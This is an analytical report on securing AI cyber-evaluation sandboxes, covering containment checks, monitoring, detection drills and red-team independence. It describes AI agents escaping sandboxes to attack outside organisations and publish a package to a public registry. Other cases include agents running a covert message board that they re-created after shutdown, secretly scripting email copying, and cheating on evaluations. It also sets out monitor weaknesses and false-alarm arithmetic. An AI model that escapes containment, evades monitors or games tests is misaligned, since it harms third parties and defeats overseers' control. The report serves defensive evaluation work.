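5. If nothing has arrived, the launch system lets the model start. If anything has arrived, or the script did not finish, the launch system refuses.

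The first step is easy to leave out, but without it a pass is very weak evidence of containment. A script might fail to reach the server because the network is closed, the script contains a typo, or the server is down. The third step covers the incident in which Anthropic's internal research model got out through the target machines rather than the one it started on. The fourth step covers an environment that lets a request out but blocks the reply. The script would then report failure even though a model could send data to the outside world.

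Anthropic now wants outside evaluators to verify their sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, states the requirement more strictly, as a check before every run and "not once at setup". The stricter version is safer for environments that change as they run, as one did when its target machines shut down partway through the research model's exercise. Repeating a scripted check takes almost no effort, so the evaluator could also run it every hour during the test.

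This script would have caught Irregular's open connection but not the unknown flaw at OpenAI. Punto Informatico's *I modelli AI scappano dalle sandbox e hackerano sistemi reali* reports a similar case, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a flaw in the sandbox of the firm Frontier Security and reached the internet.

To find flaws of this kind, somebody has to attack the sandbox. Anthropic asks evaluators to start with a static analysis, examining the configuration without running anything. They then tell the model to try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Kelly adds that the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds, that the attempt should ideally take place inside a second sandbox, and that it should go on at length because real evaluations involve thousands of runs. If a model would escape once in 1,000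 attempts, a team that made only 100 attempts would see no escape about 90 per cent of the time.

The outer sandbox makes the exercise tolerable, because a model that breaks out of the inner sandbox is still contained. It gives less protection if both sandboxes run the same software, because the flaw that let the model out of the inner one will probably let it out of the outer one too.

### Why safeguards fail together

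Evaluators usually rely on several layers of protection and hope that at least one will work. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommended "multiple, overlapping layers of security controls" for AI agents on 24 July, the same week Anthropic began its review. The advice is sensible, but how much the layers help depends on how they fail.

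Suppose three layers each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. That cause occurs 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than 1 in a million. The combined risk is therefore about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if all the failures were independent.

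If each of three layers fails with probability *p* and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause, all three fail with probability *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³. Reliability engineers in the nuclear industry have used this beta-factor model since the 1970s. With *p* at 1 in 100, the common cause accounts for most of the risk unless *β* is below about 1 in 10,000. When *β* is well above that level, adding a fourth layer of the same kind hardly helps, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible. Halving *β* roughly halves the total risk.

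The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and the real share for AI test environments could be much higher. In Irregular's case, one wrong network setting damaged four apparent layers of containment, because all four depended on the belief that the network was closed. The first was the network settings themselves. The second was the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which the wrong setting made false. The third was the model's own restraint, which the false prompt weakened. The fourth was human review, because reviewers who think the network is closed have little reason to look for real addresses in a log.

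Anthropic also found a shared cause at a higher level, because the same partner had built all the evaluations behind its four incidents. A developer that buys tests from three firms does not have three independent checks if all three rent their infrastructure from the same supplier.

The red team can look for such causes in the register's last field. If three safeguards all depend on "the environment is closed", the red team should test that assumption first, and the evaluator should try to make at least one safeguard independent of it. A firewall managed by a different engineer, with its own settings, would still block traffic after the kind of mistake Irregular made. So would a rule at the hosting company that denies all outbound connections by default. Separate arrangements cost money and slow the work, which is presumably why firms reuse one template for everything.

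### Rules that protect outsiders

A red team that tests containment could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If it tests an environment for leaks by attacking something on the internet, and the environment does leak, the attack harms a third party. Penetration testers address this risk in their contracts, which also cover what to do if they find live data. An internal team has no such contract with its employer, so it needs the same terms in written rules of engagement.

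The most important rule is that the team contacts only systems the evaluator owns or rents. This doesn't weaken the connection test, because a request that reaches the evaluator's own outside server is as strong evidence as one that reaches someone else's. If the server is rented, the team also needs to follow the hosting company's terms. The rule also excludes public services that anybody can post to. To test whether a model could publish a software package, the team should use a private copy of the registry, since the package that Mythos 5 put on the real one ran on outsiders' systems.

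Credentials in the exercise should be dummies that grant no access. Anthropic's rules for evaluators partly address this by keeping the keys to the model service outside the sandbox, where the model can't read them. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends tight permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. These measures are a useful fallback for the few keys that have to be real.

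The team should test with scripts before using capable models. A script that finds an open route sends one request and ends, while a model might carry on through it. The team needs a model only for what a script can't do, such as searching for unknown flaws, and by then the scripts should have ruled out the simple errors. Both kinds of test should stop at the first successful contact, which is enough to show that the route is open. The team doesn't need to find out how far an intruder could have gone.

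Someone outside the team should know when the exercise is running and watch the outgoing traffic. Otherwise, a real escape could be mistaken for part of the exercise. If the exercise also tests whether staff notice, most of them may need to stay uninformed, so the team has to decide in advance who knows. A named person must be able to stop everything with a switch that doesn't depend on the environment under test.

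The evaluator should also tell its customers about the exercise. An unreleased model belongs to its developer, which may restrict where it can run and whether anyone may ask it to break out. Telling the developer matters even more after a test fails. If the script gets out, every run since the last successful check is suspect, and the developer may be the only one with the full transcripts. Irregular wants a framework for sharing such evidence in place before an incident, which would speed up that exchange.

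If an exercise reaches an outside organisation despite these precautions, the team stops, keeps its logs, looks no further into what it has found and tells the organisation. The 2026 incidents showed that the team can't count on a victim to raise the alarm.

### What AISI, Anthropic and Australia changed

The AI Security Institute made its changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority. It tightened internet access controls, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. It also worked on how it makes risk decisions during testing. On 1 October it called this work a first phase and said it could resume "most evaluation activity", so some tests presumably remained on hold.

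These measures address the causes of AISI's own incident fairly directly. The work on risk decisions may be the most valuable, though it is the least visible. If register entries had expired whenever a more capable model arrived, AISI would have had to revisit the risk it had accepted for weaker models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude hacking incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". According to Captain Compliance, the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on the environment as a single layer of containment. Its new layers are explicit instructions about scope, technical checks that sandboxes are isolated, and automated monitoring that can end a task. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company's description of a classifier that detects escape attempts or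 unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it runs. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had argued for this kind of intervention, warning that detection after the event "will not be enough".

Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its past internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach an unauthorised outside resource, but models had exploited several configuration problems without compromising anything outside. If the search was thorough, configuration mistakes are more common than true escapes, which supports testing with scripts first. Anthropic still moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes its plan to have unreleased models attack the software that separates its virtual machines.

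Outside firms that run cyber evaluations on unreleased Anthropic models with reduced safeguards must now follow a set of practices, which presumably covers most of Irregular's work for the company. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox whose only internet connection is to the model. In every prompt, the evaluator specifies which targets and actions it permits and prohibits, and where the network ends.

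The prompt should also say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model finds a connection, whereas the claim would be false and the model may then doubt other parts of the prompt. Anthropic's replay experiments give this some support, since explicit prohibitions restrained Opus 4.7, but a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within a few turns. Better wording makes the prompt a stronger safeguard, but the model can still ignore it.

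One of Anthropic's practices requires evaluators to confirm whether a challenge can be solved, because models that can't finish a task often look for other ways to complete it and may leave the permitted scope. This may conflict with Irregular's practice of making some tasks impossible on purpose. The two could coexist if the evaluator knows which tasks are impossible and gives the model a working way to quit. Anthropic's January incident did not meet that condition. The evaluator could add the condition to the register as another claim, and a script could test the way to quit as easily as it tests the network.

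The Australian guidance, which ASD published on 12 November, is the most general. It is for senior leaders who authorise tests, and it focuses on tests where agents have tools, credentials or network access, or where someone has weakened the model's safeguards. ASD wants organisations to start by working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access (threat modelling). At AISI, where the network was working as designed, this might have helped more than any of Anthropic's configuration checks. ASD's July advice to validate third-party tools before use would have been relevant to OpenAI's flawed installation program.

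A red team could use Anthropic's practices almost unchanged as a list of tests, while ASD's threat modelling is better for finding claims missing from the register.

### Whether a realistic test needs the internet

Irregular calls controlled internet access "at times critical for realistic evaluations", because a scenario without it is less realistic and a test that underestimates a model fails at its purpose. Until July, AISI tested models under "deliberately permissive conditions" for a similar reason.

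The argument deserves to be taken seriously because a test that misses a dangerous ability can also hurt people, since the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Punto Informatico suggests that missing such an ability is as dangerous as giving a model too much freedom, and perhaps more so. The harm would also affect far more people than Irregular's tests, in which the models reached nine or fewer organisations.

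Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, takes the opposite position, saying in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that the right environment for such a test is "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Pilling was speaking about OpenAI, which owns its models and could in principle run them on disconnected machines. An outside evaluator usually can't, because it reaches the unreleased model over a connection to the developer. Anthropic's rule of a single permitted connection is probably as close to an air gap as a firm like Irregular can get.

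Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by identifying what the model needs the internet for. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but an evaluator can copy tools, manuals and software packages into the environment beforehand. If a scenario needs an outside server for the attacker to work from, the evaluator can use one it owns. An evaluator should not run a scenario that requires attacking real companies or deceiving real people, however realistic it would be. The remaining need is mostly for the live web, including search engines and current information about new software flaws, and a saved copy can replace some of that.

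Local copies of software can themselves give a model a way out. OpenAI's models escaped through a package cache, which needs an outside connection because it downloads software on request. Engineers can remove that route by loading a fixed copy before the test and then disconnecting it. The copy will lack any package they forgot, and a model that can't find a tool it needs may start looking elsewhere, so the engineers should try the task themselves first.

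Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a compromise proposed by Ava Callegari in the technology publication WebProNews. Testing would start with simulated networks and synthetic targets, then move to closely instrumented environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Tests would access outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for some actions. Each stage gives an internal red team a chance to find wrong assumptions while the consequences are still small.

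Irregular's case for open internet access is weaker because its post gives no figures for how much a model's score changes without that access. The firm could measure this by running the same scenario with a fixed local copy and with tightly supervised access. If the scores match, the scenario doesn't need the internet. The incidents also offer little support for open access. The runs that reached the internet put a stranger's data at risk, and the firm says it learned little about the models from them.

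Some scenarios may pass that comparison and still need a live connection. For those, the entry "the environment is closed" has to become "traffic can reach only the destinations on this list", and the script has to try to reach an owned server that is not on the list and confirm that the attempt fails. The list also needs scrutiny, because a model can affect strangers through a permitted site that accepts public posts. Mythos 5 did its damage through a public software registry, and one of AISI's agents left public messages for others. Read-only access to the listed sites would have blocked both.

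## Testing whether staff would notice and stop a straying model

An open route to the internet does less harm if somebody sees a model using it and stops the run. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the 2026 incidents had different technical causes, but that the "common failure was that they weren't being monitored." That is slightly too sweeping, because AISI's general security monitoring did eventually raise an alarm. But in each case, nobody stopped the model before it reached an outsider.

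### Why an attack on a stranger doesn't stand out

A program that scans machines, tries stolen passwords and copies a database is a clear cause for alarm in an ordinary company but the expected result in a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI, the agents in AISI's tests could attack the specified simulated networks to retrieve a hidden flag, but could not interact with anything outside those networks. A permitted act and a forbidden one can therefore differ only in their target, so an alarm that reacts to hacking techniques will go off in almost every successful run.

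Rule-breaking is not a much better signal. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an alarm for every broken instruction would also go off constantly. It would go off even when the cheating spoiled a score but harmed no one outside the test.

The destination of the traffic is more useful. In a closed environment, machines should contact only the developer's model service, so a single request to anywhere else justifies an alarm, whatever the request contains. Irregular meant the environments in its incidents to be closed, so this alarm would have gone off only when something was wrong and taken almost none of the reviewers' time. It would have been useless at AISI, where agents had open internet access and outgoing traffic was normal.

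Checking where a model connects also won't detect harm done through a permitted site, or a model interfering with its own supervision inside the environment. Catching those requires a monitor that reads what the model is doing, which is usually another AI model and will make mistakes.

### What a small error rate does to the alarms

Suppose an evaluator carries out 100,000 runs and the model attacks a real system in 10 of them, roughly the maximum that Irregular's figure implies. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise 9 real alarms (0.9 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.01 × 99,990), so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

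Cutting false alarms helps much more than making the monitor more sensitive, because even a perfect catch rate would add only one real alarm. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of good runs, about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 1 good run in 11,000.

At 10 minutes per alarm, 1,009 alarms would take one person about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work. A job of 5,000 runs would produce about 50 alarms, which one person could review in a long day. In nearly two-thirds of such jobs, none of the alarms would be real, and a reviewer would dismiss about 111 false alarms for every real one. A reviewer whose last hundred alarms were false will probably read the next one less carefully. Airports have the same problem with baggage scanners, and they address it by occasionally adding a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a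 real bag.

A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it checks only flagged runs, catches 90 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. About 8 real alarms and 50 false ones would reach a human, but roughly one more incident would be missed. OpenAI's new system has a similar structure, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a human should step in. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes. If both run on the same underlying model, they may misjudge the same runs, and the second will remove fewer false alarms than expected.

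Unlike most companies, an evaluator can stop a model first and investigate afterwards. A hospital that shuts down its computers over a false alarm may hurt patients, but an evaluator can repeat the test run. However, a strict monitor may stop the most capable runs most often, which would lead the evaluator to underestimate the model. The evaluator should therefore tell the developer how many runs the monitor stopped and what happened in the repeat runs.

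### Whether more manual review helps

In August, Irregular promised more manual review, though it considers manual review insufficient. The obvious objection is that doing more of it still won't be enough.

The objection is right about random checks. Anthropic found 6 bad runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of catching at least one of the six (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶). Reading 3,000 would have raised the chance to 12 per cent, and an even chance would have required reading about 15,400. These figures assume that the reader recognises a bad run on sight.

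However, four of the six came from a single evaluation. If Anthropic ran that evaluation 400 times, a number chosen only for illustration, someone who read 50 of those runs would have had about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. So reading a few dozen runs of each scenario is a better use of time than sampling from all the runs together, at least if the evaluator has few enough scenarios to cover. Irregular's reviewers could also start near the end of each transcript, because its incidents usually came late in a run.

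Irregular can be right on both counts if the extra hours go to runs that something else has flagged. After its incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with a combination of automated scanning and expert reading. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate closely and then check their interpretation against the transcript. People also notice things that no monitor was programmed to look for. The outsiders in AISI's case had no special tools for watching AI agents, but one maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

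The objection still applies if Irregular spreads the extra hours evenly over its transcripts, or if staff read the transcripts only after a job has finished, when they could discover an attack but not stop it.

### How AISI and OpenAI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

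An hour is a good response time, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nearly all the delay came before the alarm. The alarm also involved some luck, because an unusual kind of traffic triggered it, not an attack on a third party. AISI accepts that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but that such monitoring should have been running from the start.

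AISI already employed specialists who could have noticed that its own cyber evaluation had no dedicated monitor. They had been red-teaming the internal monitors of leading AI companies, and AISI published early lessons from that work on 23 July, two days before the activity began. An internal red team with the same skills would have had a reason to check AISI's own monitoring first.

The AI Security Institute has since added live monitoring, which it designed to block out-of-scope actions as well as flag them. Blocking is more valuable because a flag depends on somebody reading it in time.

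OpenAI was slower than AISI to detect a problem in July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI later expanded its monitoring and tested it on a replay of the recorded activity. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

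All these times are OpenAI's own claims. The September one is better evidence because nobody knew then that a breach was coming. In the replay, the engineers already knew what the agents had done and may have designed the system with that incident in mind. A replay also can't show how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary week, or whether a person on a night shift would have believed this alarm. However, the 18 minutes cover only the time until a human starts reading, not the time until the model stops.

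Agents can do a lot in that time. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the July intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. If the agents worked at a steady pace, they took about five actions a minute, which would be about 90 in 18 minutes and nearly 300 in AISI's hour. Some of those actions would be harmless, but an evaluator should still set its targets in minutes.

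### How a detection drill works

A detection drill lets an evaluator measure its own response times without waiting for an incident. The red team plants a harmless test event without telling the reviewers, then times four stages: the alarm, the human decision, the shutdown and the notice to those affected.

An evaluator can learn most of what it needs to know from two kinds of staged event. In the first, a script inside a practice environment sends a request to a server that the evaluator owns but has not put on the list of permitted destinations. This tests the network alarm. In the second, the team takes the transcript of a past bad run, changes the names and slips it into the queue of runs awaiting review. This tests the monitors and the people who read transcripts. It is also the only practical way to find out whether a monitor's catch rate is really 90 per cent. The team should keep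 both kinds of event out of a customer's live runs, where they could change the model's behaviour and spoil the score.

The Vanguard USA reports that the American agencies suggest placing canaries in test environments to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. A canary is a decoy that nothing should touch, such as a fake password file. It detects a straying model but doesn't show whether staff respond to the alert. The red team can check that by setting off a canary itself.

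If no alarm sounds, the team looks for the event in the raw logs. If it isn't there, the evaluator isn't recording that kind of event, and adjusting the monitor won't help. If the monitor missed an event that was logged, the engineers need to change its rules or its threshold. The monitor may also not have been running. The American agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, and the team can test this by switching off the monitor during a practice run and confirming that the run stops.

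Staff who expect drills may dismiss a real alarm as another exercise. The evaluator can guard against this by requiring staff to treat every alarm as real until they have stopped the run. The person holding the record of planted events tells them whether it was a drill only after the run has stopped.

### When the alarm arrives and nobody acts

IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes two simultaneous CISA exercises that showed how much the human stage matters. A SOC, or security operations centre, is the group that watches an organisation's alerts. CISA's red team used the same methods against a government services body, which CISA calls Organization A, and a water and wastewater operator, Organization B.

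Staff at Organization B investigated a medium-severity alert about a program behaving oddly and took the three affected workstations off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut the connection used by CISA's red team. The red team had to restart from the assumption that an intruder was already inside, and the defenders later caught the team again at the machine that linked the office network to the industrial one.

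Organization A received alerts too, but nobody acted on them. Ordinary business activity had set off thousands of false alarms, many of them rated more severe, and the real alerts were lost among them. Its several security centres used different products and couldn't see each other's screens. The red team, which was reading the security staff's email, saw defenders look into a server, fail to find out who owned it or what it did, and close the alert as a false alarm.

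The comparison is limited because the two organisations do different work, Organization B's alert was plainer, and two cases can't show how much of the difference came from the staff. Organization B's quick responses delayed the loss of its Windows network but didn't prevent it, because somebody had left a password in a readable file.

Even so, an AI evaluator could easily have the same problems as Organization A. The calculation above shows the same flood of false alarms. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists operational silos among the main obstacles, and an evaluator and the developer that hires it can form one if the evaluator watches the network while the developer holds the full transcripts. A drill involving both companies would show whether an alert at one reaches someone at the other. The unidentified server is a reason to give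 reviewers the assumption register, which names an owner for every claim about the environment.

CISA also recommends giving network defenders real authority. At an evaluator that delivers results in 48 to 72 hours, a reviewer who stops a run may delay a customer's release. If a drill shows that the reviewer recognised the event at once but spent 40 minutes looking for a manager, better software won't help. The evaluator has to let reviewers stop runs without permission and accept that some stops will be mistakes.

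### Stopping the run and telling those affected

A stop command can fail without anyone noticing. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, describes a hypothetical case in which an operator withdraws an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent that the system had delegated work to keeps issuing changes through a separate service. The article proposes that operators confirm a shutdown from independent records. In a drill, the team can let a harmless script start a second script elsewhere in the practice environment, order a shutdown, and then watch for requests to the evaluator's outside server. If requests keep arriving after the screen shows "stopped", the shutdown reached only part of the system.

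OpenAI researchers said at the Black Hat security conference in August that the company's agents had used an internal software-package system as a message board for weeks. The company rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method and resumed collaborating. A drill should therefore continue for some time after the shutdown, because a check in the first minute would have made OpenAI's clean-up look successful.

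The shutdown also has to preserve the evidence. The American agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible, but also preserving environments as far as an investigation requires. These aims conflict if the system automatically deletes an environment when a run ends. After each drill, someone who doesn't know what the red team planted should try to reconstruct the event from what remains. Before agents restart, the agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The evaluator can repeat the drill at that point.

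The last stage is warning the affected outside organisation. During a drill, a colleague should play that organisation, because a practice warning sent to a real company could cause panic. The drill is timed until the colleague has a message explaining what happened, when it happened and which accounts or data to check. If the message is late, it will usually be because nobody knew whom to contact, the lawyers had not agreed on wording in advance, or the logs didn't record what the model had accessed. The NCSC asks for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens", and a timed drill is a reasonable test of whether a plan is clear.

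Irregular seems to have notified its customers fairly quickly, since OpenAI heard from it about two days after Anthropic raised the problem. For comparison, a bill in the US Senate would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. But nobody had noticed anything for about six months before Anthropic raised the problem, so Irregular has far more to gain from detecting problems sooner than from notifying customers faster.

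### Whether containment has improved faster than detection

Verma contrasts the lag in detection with how quickly AI companies tightened containment after the summer's incidents. One reason to expect such a gap is that containment is easier to check than monitoring. A script either reaches the outside server or it doesn't, and engineers can close an open route the same day. A monitor's reliability is a matter of degree, depends on what the model does, and can fall when a new model arrives even if nobody has changed the monitor.

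AISI's research supports the concern about detection. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and have limits that researchers understand poorly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch leading models misbehaving and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

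OpenAI's figures suggest the opposite, since the time to an alarm fell from days in July to minutes in September. But in both cases the model had crossed a network boundary. Better containment makes that kind of event easier to detect, because an unexpected connection stands out more when the network allows fewer connections.

Misbehaviour inside the boundary is harder to detect. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them or sent an email, so no network alarm would have gone off, and only a monitor or a person examining the agent's work could have found the scripts. Verma's argument is strongest for cases like this one. An evaluator that plants only network escapes in its drills will get good results, but only on the easier part of the problem, so some planted events should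 be transcripts in which the model misbehaves without leaving the test environment.

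## Keeping an internal team independent

A failed detection drill embarrasses the people on duty, and fixing the fault may delay work for a customer, so whoever ran the drill must be able to report the result without risking their job. Organisations usually try to ensure this with a charter, a short document that sets out a team's powers and whom it answers to. Irregular has not published one for its new team.

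### What the charter has to settle

The charter should start by stating who appoints and removes the team's leader, because a manager who can sack the leader can get round every other protection. Internal auditors have faced this problem for decades. Under the standards of their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, the head of audit answers to the board for the substance of the work, and the board has a say in hiring and dismissing that person. An executive can still handle routine administration.

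Irregular is probably too small for its red team to report to anyone without a conflict of interest. Nevo, as chief technology officer, presumably oversees the engineers whose work the team would criticise. Lahav has to win contracts and meet deadlines, and directors who represent investors want the company to grow. A director with no role in sales or engineering is probably the least bad person for the team to report to.

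A red team can also be too distant from the organisation it challenges. In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described several ways red teams fail. Some lose their independence from the organisation, and others sit so far from its decisions that managers treat them as critics on the sidelines. An evaluator could avoid both problems by letting its own board control the red team leader's job while the leader works alongside the engineers every day.

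The charter also has to say what the team may see. The team needs the network settings, prompts, transcripts and some of the customer's information. In Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, Irregular blames the incidents partly on its own wrong "internet exit" setting and partly on a particular set-up in its customers' software. A team that could examine only Irregular's systems would have struggled to see how the two interacted. Developers will be reluctant to share details of unreleased models, so the evaluator should agree this access in the contract. The team's findings also need protection, since a list of untested gaps is useful to an attacker.

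The hardest choice is whether the team can halt a run. Managers under deadline can easily overrule a team that only advises. If the team has an absolute veto, it becomes responsible for the decision, and engineers may stop looking for problems themselves. A compromise is to let the team hold a run until a named executive accepts the risk in writing. Even that can cause a long delay, since a 24-hour hold uses up a third of a 72-hour job and half of a 48-hour one. The power to keep a faulty environment out of the firm's reusable library may be more useful, because the team can use it before any customer is waiting. Whatever the team's powers, anyone watching a straying model should be able to order an emergency stop.

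Someone then has to respond to the findings. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends tracking each problem, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fix causes no new problem. Without those steps, it warns, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". It also accepts that an organisation needn't act on every risk the team raises. That is reasonable as long as whoever declines to act signs the decision and gives a reason, so that everyone can later see what the firm knew.

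The last choice is whether team members also build the tests they attack. At Irregular, the engineers who picked the colliding company name apparently also checked it. People who have just chosen a name want it to be unused, so they are poorly placed to check it. Audit standards deal with this by presuming that auditors can't be objective about work they were responsible for in the past year.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that red teams question a system from its earliest conception, when changes are easy to make, and a strict ban on involvement would prevent this. But a member who sits in on design meetings will start to feel responsible for the result. The firm can have members question a design without writing any of it, and assign the later attack to a member who was not in those meetings.

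### The EU's rules on internal testers

European Union rules for banks settle many of these choices. Since January 2025, Regulation 2022/2554, known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required the more important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate real attackers' methods against the firm's live systems, without warning the staff who defend those systems.

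Article 26 normally requires a test at least every three years. A firm may use its own employees as testers, but it must then hire external ones "every three tests". The big banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly, where a failure could do the most damage, may only use external testers.

Article 27 sets the conditions for using internal testers, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022), a consultancy's copy of the law. Internal testers must meet the same general requirements as external ones, including expertise, insurance, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. A public authority must approve their use, verify that the firm has "sufficient dedicated resources", and ensure that the firm avoids conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test. The provider of threat intelligence must come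 from outside the firm.

The last condition matters because the threat intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and proposes the scenarios. If insiders did this, they could, perhaps without realising it, choose attacks that the firm was already good at stopping. An evaluator's internal red team has the same weakness when it writes its own list of tests. An outsider could contribute some entries in the assumption register even if employees ran all the tests.

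The technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) require a firm that uses internal testers to have a written policy and review it periodically. The policy must include criteria for judging conflicts of interest and provide for training. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the previous 12 months.

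The Commission does not explain its 12-month requirement. The rule presumably ensures that internal testers know the firm, and it stops a firm from hiring a tester for a single exercise and calling the result internal. The audit standards instead call for a year away from the work under review. An engineer who joined Irregular in January 2026 and spent the year building test networks would fail both rules in December. In a young company, few people will have been there long enough to know the systems without having recently built some of them.

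Another provision requires that internal testing not weaken the organisation's general defences or take too many resources from other technology work during a test. This would be awkward for a small firm, because an evaluator's best candidates for the red team are probably also the people best able to monitor live runs. Moving three of them could make the firm less safe for a while.

The Commission also separates the attackers from the people who manage the test. A small control team inside the firm runs the test, and public officials oversee it. The control team's leader may suspend the test if data or services are at serious risk. The regulation strongly encourages authorities to keep the officials who oversee a test from supervising the same firm during the test, partly because the test is meant to help the firm learn. An evaluator could likewise keep drill results out of its staff appraisals.

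The rules most useful to Irregular cover what happens after the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, the defenders write their own, and the two groups replay the test together. The tested firm must then produce a plan that gives, for each finding, the root cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it. An evaluator could adopt this format without a regulator.

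The rules allow nine years between external tests, since a firm can test once every three years and use an external team for every third test. Adding an outsider to the firm's own team doesn't shorten the wait, because the Commission counts a mixed team as internal. The timetable also suits banks better than AI evaluators. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, or 28 times as long as a 72-hour evaluation. An evaluator would do better to schedule external teams by number of tests than by years. If its red team ran a full exercise every month, with an external team for every third one, outsiders would take part every quarter.

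### When the guards' employer supplied the attackers

American nuclear power plants show what can happen when one company has an interest on both sides of a security test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found serious weaknesses in these exercises. The attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and plants sometimes used more guards than usual.

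The industry responded with a permanent, specially trained attack force. In 2004 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants. At many plants, Wackenhut's attackers would therefore face the company's own guards, and it had a commercial reason to want the guards to win.

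In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported on a security exercise held the previous summer at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where Wackenhut supplied the guards. Two members of the guard force had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, which made the results unreliable. Y-12 is outside the NRC's system, but the case showed how easily defenders could get an advantage.

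The GAO told Congress in September 2004 that the arrangement raised questions about the attack force's independence. The NRC acknowledged that people might perceive a conflict of interest. It kept the contractor but separated the roles. Attackers had to meet the NRC's training standards and could not take part in an exercise at their own home site. The NRC, rather than Wackenhut, planned and evaluated the exercises.

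In 2005 Congress required the exercises at least every three years and told the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. But it let the NRC decide how much mitigation was necessary, and Wackenhut kept the contract. GAO staff watched three of the new exercises for a 2006 report and found that the programme had improved. They also found that a lapse in protecting one attack plan might have helped the plant's guards perform better.

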